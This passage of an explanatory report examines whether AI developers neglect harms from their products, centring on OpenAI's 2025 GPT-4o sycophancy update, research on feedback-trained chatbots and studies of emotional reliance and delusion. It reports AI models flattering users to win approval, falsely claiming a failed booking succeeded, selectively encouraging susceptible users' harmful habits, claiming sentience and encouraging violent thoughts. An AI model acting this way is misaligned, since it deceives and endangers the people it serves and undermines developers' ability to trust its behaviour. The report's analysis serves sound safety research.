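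However, the settlement with the states will also set up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026). It requires an independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, as Bansal and Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). They quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Lawsuits may therefore lead to more research without much more of it being published.

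Avoiding research is also legally riskier than this argument implies. Negligence can depend on what a careful company should have known, so ignorance is not a complete defence. One of the states' main claims was that Meta had made deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms. A company that promptly publishes an unwelcome result is much harder to accuse of hiding it, although it can still be sued for leaving the product unchanged. The Meta cases give companies a stronger reason to avoid secret research than to avoid research altogether, but a company can avoid secret research either by publishing its studies or by not doing them.

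At least one AI developer chose to publish after seeing what happened to Facebook. OpenAI released its trial with MIT on the psychological effects of chatbot use in March 2025, three and a half years after the leak. That rules out the strongest version of the argument, that no sensible company would study such effects in public. It is weaker evidence of how a developer behaves under legal pressure, because at that point neither had families sued OpenAI over suicides nor had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened its inquiry into companion chatbots.

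### How chatbots differ

Meta's guidelines for its chatbots show that a company can create damaging documents without studying harm. In August 2025 Reuters reported that these internal guidelines allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A developer has to write down what its model may do so that the people who train and test it can apply the same rules. The guidelines therefore showed what Meta was willing to permit, whether or not anyone had studied how such conversations affected children.

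A year later, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, as Hay and colleagues report. He also ordered it to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss sexualized interactions with a child. A journalist's questions prompted the earlier change and a lawsuit prompted this one, so neither is evidence that Meta's research had led it to act.

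The New Mexico ruling also illustrates a legal difference between chatbots and social networks. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230 as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as infinite scroll. Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge did restrict the chatbots, however. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer will probably find it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for the content. A study showing harm is therefore a greater legal risk for the developer, who also has more reason to find the harm before a plaintiff does.

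Researchers can look at public posts on Instagram or open test accounts to see what the app recommends, but they can't study private conversations with a chatbot in these ways. A user who sues a chatbot developer, however, can often produce the conversation, while a teenager who spent years scrolling through Instagram may have no comparable record of what she saw. So avoiding research does less to protect a developer when the plaintiff has a transcript.

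Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so a daily time limit reduces the advertising it can sell. Some chatbot companies instead charge a flat monthly fee, so they earn the same amount whether a customer talks for ten minutes a day or five hours, and the heavier user costs more to serve. This weakens the financial case for ignoring dependence but does not remove it, since a person who relies on a chatbot for companionship is unlikely to cancel. In late 2026, only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users paid for a subscription, and OpenAI had begun to turn to advertising for the rest.

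## The GPT-4o sycophancy update and whether it was an alignment failure

Most of what outsiders know about Meta's research on teenagers came from a leak and from lawsuits, but OpenAI published its own account of a failed ChatGPT update within about a week of the update's release. Two posts describe how the company trained and tested the new model, and the second explains why it released the model despite some staff members' doubts. The case interests alignment researchers as well as critics of the product because training produced a fault that OpenAI's own rules for the model discouraged. If this was an alignment failure, a developer that neglects harms from its current products is also ignoring evidence about its future ones.

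### From training to rollback

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of fresh data, user feedback and memory of users' earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward signal, or training score, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted signals of this kind, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

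The new model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing the results with the old version's, and those users liked the new version. Some staff who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

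*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The version was known internally as HH. By then the daily and weekly return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user.

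The two accounts conflict over what OpenAI knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But even on OpenAI's account, staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its written rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it.

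OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worrying replies included encouraging slogans for someone posing as a person with an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter item that relays a Bloomberg report.

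By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two posts, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

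### How approval turns into flattery

A reward model can learn a slight preference for warm replies from human ratings. The April update suggests that a chatbot may become sycophantic if its developer then changes the weight given to such preferences.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether an angry message she sent her sister was fair. ChatGPT could candidly say that part of it was unfair, or flatter her by saying she was completely justified. The main reward signal, based on accuracy and the company's rules, is 7.0 for the candid reply and 6.5 for the flattering one. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of candid replies and 85% of flattering ones, or 7.0 and 8.5 on the same scale. If users' ratings make up a share *w* of the total weight, the candid reply always scores 7.0 and the flattering reply scores 6.5 + 2*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 25%.

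Even a small lead in score has a large effect on which reply the model gives. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, training multiplies the odds of giving the higher-scoring reply rather than the other by e^(d/β), where *d* is the difference in score and β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model flattered one time in five before training.

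| Weight on users' ratings | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 1% |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 40% | 7.0 | 7.3 | 83% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights. But the example shows how changing the weights alone could make a mostly candid model sycophantic, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

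They also suggest why the A/B test did not reveal the problem. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it measured users' approval of a model that had been trained on users' approval. Tracking return visits would not help either if flattery brings people back. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which replies that endorsed users' delusions correlated with longer conversations. The correlation may not be causal, but a company that looked only at its usage figures would have counted those conversations as successes.

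### An experiment that came first

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested this kind of training on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

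Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The most troubling result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Williams and colleagues made some of the simulated users dependent and easily led, and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still advising everyone else properly. The susceptible users' background descriptions portrayed them as gullible, which made them easy to identify, but the researchers report that the result held without this clue. In April 2025, 2% of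 ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people.

The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case there was no difference. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

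Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose settings in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings. Their experiment shows what training on feedback can produce, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The April update also did not repeat their result, in which the model learned to target susceptible users. GPT-4o flattered people so widely that they mocked it in public, and nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that it treated susceptible users differently. Flattery aimed at only one user in fifty would have been much harder to detect.

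### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how common AI flattery is and how it affects people. The 11 models tested, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

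The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the disapproving one (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends (about half a point). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving chatbot, so a developer would benefit from leaving the flattery in.

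The comparison probably overstates the harm of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the instructions for the live conversations. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation, and some of the measured gap may come from the second chatbot making people more contrite. The researchers had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies for approval. They also measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later did it.

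Even so, the experiments showed an effect on adults, most of whom had no particular vulnerability. According to the preprint, the tests used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI's product was already sycophantic before the update that made the problem famous.

### The argument, premise by premise

Alignment research is about getting AI systems to do what their developers and users actually want. The argument that the April update belongs to that subject runs as follows:

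1. Training made GPT-4o pursue users' approval, which was only a proxy for the honest and useful help that OpenAI wanted.
2. OpenAI's tests did not reveal this before release.
3. The resulting behaviour harmed users.
4. Harms from products already in use are therefore early evidence of how alignment fails.

The first premise has good support. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that sycophantic models may win approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving their answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, also treats sycophancy as a case of the pursuit of helpfulness going wrong. OpenAI's commercial aims complicate this, because the company wanted people to come back and HH made them more likely to. But it had told its models in writing not to flatter, so the behaviour contradicted its stated aim.

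OpenAI's launch process did not catch the sycophancy in the April update because it included no test for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A test can detect sycophancy without settling who is right in a quarrel, because a model that tells each party it was right must be flattering at least one of them. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, a later test of social sycophancy, models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts in 48% of cases, according to *When the market asks no price*. The April episode is thus weak evidence that alignment faults are hard to detect, and much better evidence that a developer may fail to look for one it already knows about.

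The claim about harm is the weakest of the three, at least for the update itself. HH was in general use for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but those cases span a much longer period, and the conversations may not have caused the crises. Cheng and colleagues support a more modest claim, that flattery makes many people slightly surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace. That harm is plausible at ChatGPT's scale, but nobody measured it in HH's users.

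The argument does not depend on that premise, however. A model that sacrifices honesty to win approval is misaligned even if no user is harmed, though harm makes the fault more important.

To reach its conclusion, the argument must assume that the same thing will happen in more capable systems. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, since the problem lies in the feedback and not in the method. This is reasonable, but their results only partly support it. When they tried to train over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful.

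### Was it just a bad product decision?

Some writers see the episode as a product fault. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first post rather thin (Willison, 2025), but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, only for "an AI personality bug". *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* treats sycophancy as a psychosocial safety concern "rather than a technical alignment problem". On this view, the important facts are that OpenAI's staff had doubts, that its managers gave more weight to the usage figures, and that GPT-4o had no part in the decision.

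Calling the update a product decision explains the release but not where the behaviour came from. A more cautious manager would have kept HH away from the public, but the model would still have learned to flatter, so the product decision does not rule out an alignment failure.

The objection is much stronger for the months that followed. OpenAI told users that the version it restored gave "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a late March release known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company went back to GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. By then the flattery was a known problem, so it persisted mainly because of OpenAI's priorities.

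This history also weakens the reply that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It did remove HH within days, helped by having an older version ready and by complaints from many users. But people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model until August.

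### Does flattery tell us anything about more dangerous systems?

Much research on loss of control is driven by the fear that a future system will have its own goals and deceive its developer to protect them. But GPT-4o did not hide its flattery or resist when OpenAI replaced it. Someone could therefore accept the argument so far and still think the episode provides almost no evidence about scheming.

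When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was quite often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. But they warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

The episode is better evidence about developers than about scheming. OpenAI's ordinary checks let through a fault that the model did nothing to conceal and that users spotted within hours, so they would be a poor defence against a model that hid its faults. OpenAI could answer that it tests for frontier risks separately and more thoroughly. This is probably true, but it supports the critics' charge of neglect. In its second post OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than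 its process for the safety risks it tracked. It also had research under way on emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the launch process, so the staff who decided whether to release HH had no test based on it.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which examines the written arguments developers might use to show that a frontier model is safe, notes that some definitions of dangerous misalignment leave out harms from sycophancy. One influential proposal requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The paper asks whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale. Such a threshold is sensible for deciding when to stop a launch but bad for deciding what to study, because researchers can learn about a fault more easily and safely before it does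 that much damage.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and said that behavioural problems could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

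OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. It planned to end other companies' access to the ChatGPT version of the model on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a page of aggregated reports. By then, families were suing OpenAI over deaths they linked to GPT-4o.

Later models seem to flatter less. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, citing an October 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal. Two outside tests also found improvements. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has also built a new evaluation with the help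 of more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress as well as emergencies, so it includes the kind of advice that Cheng and colleagues studied.

OpenAI therefore now measures sycophancy, which it did not do before launching HH. But a lower score does not show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that scored badly, especially one that users in an A/B test liked. The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise would be a launch that it delayed or changed because of a bad sycophancy score.

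## Studies of emotional reliance and distress among ChatGPT users

Five weeks before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI published research with the MIT Media Lab on whether people were becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The research combined an automated analysis of real conversations with a month-long trial. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated how many of its users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to the chatbot. These studies are some of the best evidence developers have against the charge of neglect, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the studies could detect and how late they came.

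### What OpenAI found in real conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations with emotional content, such as affection or a request for support. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. They studied a random sample of the feature's users and a group of "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

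A language model, called a classifier, answered set questions about the conversations, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations themselves. The team ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, reports nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to be the number of checks rather than conversations.

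Even most power users rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth regularly had emotional content in their conversations, and for a few people it appeared in more than half. In a survey that received 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than the random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People who called it a friend also set off the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers were detecting something real.

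OpenAI's summary concluded that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. This is well supported as a claim about the share of conversations. An earlier check of nearly 400,000 conversations had found most emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice as in text, so a study of voice users should have found more emotion than a study of all users. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare use could involve many people, and Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group can disappear in an average.

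They also followed power users over time. The share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for some. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the rise or whether something else in these users' lives, such as a bereavement, had led them to use it this way. Only an experiment could begin to separate these explanations.

### A month-long trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report on 981 adults who completed a trial that asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice. They also assigned one of three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal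 one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- contact with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, including distress at being separated from it
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

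Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The differences were small, with an estimated effect on dependence of −0.11 for the expressive voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. These advantages faded with longer daily use. Among heavier users, those with the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those with text.

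People with the expressive voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If the voice led people to spend more time and the extra time harmed them, comparing people who used ChatGPT "for the same amount of time" would leave out that harm.

The result that best fits the critics' fears is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so random assignment can't rule out other explanations for this result. Someone having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more and also see less of their friends. The link was also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between total time and the change in contact with other people. Squaring that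 figure shows that time can account for about 5% of the variation between participants.

Across all nine groups, participants became slightly less lonely and also saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with one another, but it can't compare using ChatGPT with not using it. Phang and colleagues list the missing group among the things they would change. Meta's Mercury project, which the company allegedly buried, was better designed in this respect because it had people stop using Facebook.

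The trial also had little chance of observing severe harm, since its heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and if those who felt worse were more likely to leave, the results look too favourable. Both studies excluded people who said they were under 18.

Still, some of the findings were specific enough to act on. A classifier flagged the expressive voice for ignoring the user's boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, perhaps because voice chatbots interrupt people. Fang and colleagues also suggested that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more and encourage them to spend time with other people.

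### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes to GPT-5 and estimated how many users showed signs of three problems. The numbers of people in the table are the percentages multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users Altman had given earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Replies that passed OpenAI's test, previous and new GPT-5 | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
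|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The rows can't be added together, since one person may show signs of more than one problem. The figures also don't show why people were using ChatGPT. The arithmetic in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* is correct, but the article describes the 560,000 as people who turn to ChatGPT for mental health help. Some of them may not think they need help, such as a user who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing his thoughts.

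The reliability of the percentages depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose a share *p* of users are in crisis, and the classifier correctly flags a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. It then flags a share *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all users.

If the classifier behind the 0.07% figure catches 80% of real cases and never flags anyone by mistake, the true share is 0.0875%, or 700,000 people. If it catches the same 80% but also wrongly flags three in 10,000 healthy users, the true number is about 400,000. If it wrongly flags six in 10,000, the true number is about 100,000. A classifier that is right about 99.94% of healthy users could therefore overstate the number of cases more than fivefold.

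These error rates are hypothetical. OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones, and the company may have corrected for them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The classifier probably also misses some people, because it can't detect symptoms they don't reveal in the conversation.

Even a perfect classifier could not show whether ChatGPT had done any harm, because some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and talking to ChatGPT may help some of them. OpenAI could get better evidence of cause from the A/B tests it already runs. If signs of delusion were more common among people who received one version, that version would be the likely reason. Phang and colleagues argue that people should consent before joining an experiment on their emotional well-being.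 This is a good reason not to set up a test that risks harm, but a weaker reason not to check for harm in a test the company is already running to see which version people prefer.

### Objections to the figures

Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion that developed in his conversations with ChatGPT. He escaped it with help from Google's Gemini. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, later studied the case. Adler argued in a New York Times essay that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about such problems, according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*.

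The October percentages can't settle that argument because they describe a single moment, and OpenAI gave no earlier figure. If the share of users with signs of psychosis had fallen from 0.2% in the spring to 0.07%, that would suggest OpenAI's changes were working, but a rise from 0.02% would mean something was going badly wrong.

Outsiders can't check the estimates either. In March, OpenAI published its classifiers' instructions, so anyone with a set of conversations could try them. The October post describes detailed guides to good and bad replies but doesn't include them.

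OpenAI anticipated part of this objection. It called the numbers initial estimates, explained that small changes in method have a large effect when cases are so rare, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. These caveats are true, but a company that improves its classifier can preserve the trend by running the old and new versions side by side for a while and publishing both results.

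OpenAI published an estimate that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common in real use than with the August version of GPT-5. It is hard to know what this means for users without a starting rate, because a 65% fall could be from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 4% to 1.4%.

Some of the jump in the table from 27% to 92% reflects how OpenAI chose the test questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests for reliance and mental health around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly.

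The clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated test. In conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the clinicians found 39% fewer bad replies than with GPT-4o, while failures on the automated test fell by about 89%, from 73% to 8%. The two comparisons use different older models, so their results needn't match. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better guide, even though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

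### Real chat logs from 19 people

OpenAI used classifiers to analyze millions of conversations without anyone reading them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead obtained the logs of 19 people who had been harmed, or whose families said they had, and looked through every one. Some logs came through the researchers' own survey and others through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, compared with an average of about 300 in the MIT trial.

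The researchers defined 28 types of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label the logs. They compared its labels with 560 of their own and found that the model's labels agreed with theirs almost as well as theirs agreed with one another's.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

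Moore and colleagues chose people who had already come to harm and excluded chat logs without signs of delusion, so they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. If chatbots flatter everyone in 80% of their messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. OpenAI has both kinds of conversation and could compare them.

*DelusionEval* (August 2026) used transcripts from 18 such users to test newer chatbots, which still behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals. The problem therefore did not end with GPT-4o.

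### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically give a deluded person a chatbot that might make them worse, but they can simulate such a person. Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York (CUNY) and colleagues there and at King's College London invented a user called Lee, who is depressed and withdrawn but has no history of psychosis. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes how Lee begins by idly wondering whether the world is a computer simulation and ends up convinced of it.

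The researchers gave five models 16 test prompts on subjects such as suicide and giving up psychiatric medication, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*. They tried the prompts with no conversation history, with a short one and with a longer one of 116 messages. GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and their answers became more dangerous with a longer history. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and became firmer as the history grew. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that when Lee asked for help with a letter explaining his theories to his family, GPT-5.2 refused and proposed a different letter.

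Nicholls concludes that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, since some companies' models avoid it. Two models in the test held up over a long conversation, which is enough to support that conclusion, though a test with one invented patient can't show how often any of these models would fail with real patients.

The much larger test by Transluce, published on 31 August 2026, ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges checked for. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Chinese models did worse overall, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

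Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, without any safeguards that ChatGPT and the other apps had added, which may have made those models look worse than they were for the public. But among the models Transluce could test both ways, the apps were generally no safer than the API, apart from showing banners that point people to sources of help. This weakens the claim by some developers that outside tests miss the protections in their products.

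Most of the remaining failures occurred when a user in crisis asked for help with a task. A newer model would almost never encourage suicide, but it might help write a farewell note or a story that was plainly about the user's own death. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the same reply often urged the user to seek support. A test that checked only for a helpline number would count that reply as a success.

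Transluce had information about real users, which outside researchers usually lack. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but no conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make the simulated users more realistic, and published a dataset based on this material and a template of its agreements with the companies. It still had to rely on the companies to scan the right chats and describe them accurately, but the arrangement shows that a developer can give outsiders useful data without handing over private conversations.

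### Did the research come too late?

OpenAI has studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT and published results unfavourable to the company, so the charge that it ignores this harm is wrong, at least from March 2025. The more serious complaint is that hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then.

OpenAI had some warning. Phang and colleagues built their classifiers partly on material from GPT-4o's 2024 red-teaming, and they write that earlier testing had also found qualities associated with emotional attachment. Yet in 2025 the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", according to the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

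Part of the delay was unavoidable, because some harms are so rare that a developer can find them only by studying a very large number of users after release. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis in a given week, a trial of 981 people will include fewer than one such person on average.

That defence doesn't apply to the trial itself. Phang and colleagues say one advantage of such trials is that researchers can test versions the public can't yet use. OpenAI could have spent a month comparing text with an expressive voice before it started selling Advanced Voice Mode. A trial of that size would have been too small to detect psychosis, but it could have picked up any tendency by the model to keep people talking or ignore their boundaries.

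OpenAI can also fairly be criticized for doing too little with its findings on reliance in the seven months after it published them. The research played no part in the decision to release the April 2025 update. OpenAI waited until October to announce that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models. It also began training its models to encourage contact with other people, much as Fang and colleagues had suggested.

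OpenAI's later models did much better in outside tests, but not all other companies made similar progress. The CUNY and King's College team posted its results for Grok and Gemini in April 2026, almost six months after OpenAI published its estimate of how many people might be at risk.

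## How Anthropic and OpenAI study their users' conversations

OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis by running classifiers over their conversations. A classifier detects only what it was built to detect, so a developer that relies on classifiers alone can miss a harm that none of its staff have thought of. Anthropic built a tool called Clio partly to find such harms. It has since used Clio to study emotional conversations with Claude and conversations in which Claude may have led people into false beliefs or choices they regretted. In a major 2025 study, OpenAI instead examined what people use ChatGPT for.

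### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which Claude does most of the reading:

1. A small, cheap version of Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
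3. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It picks *k* centre points and shifts them to make the total squared distance from each summary to its nearest centre as small as it can.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
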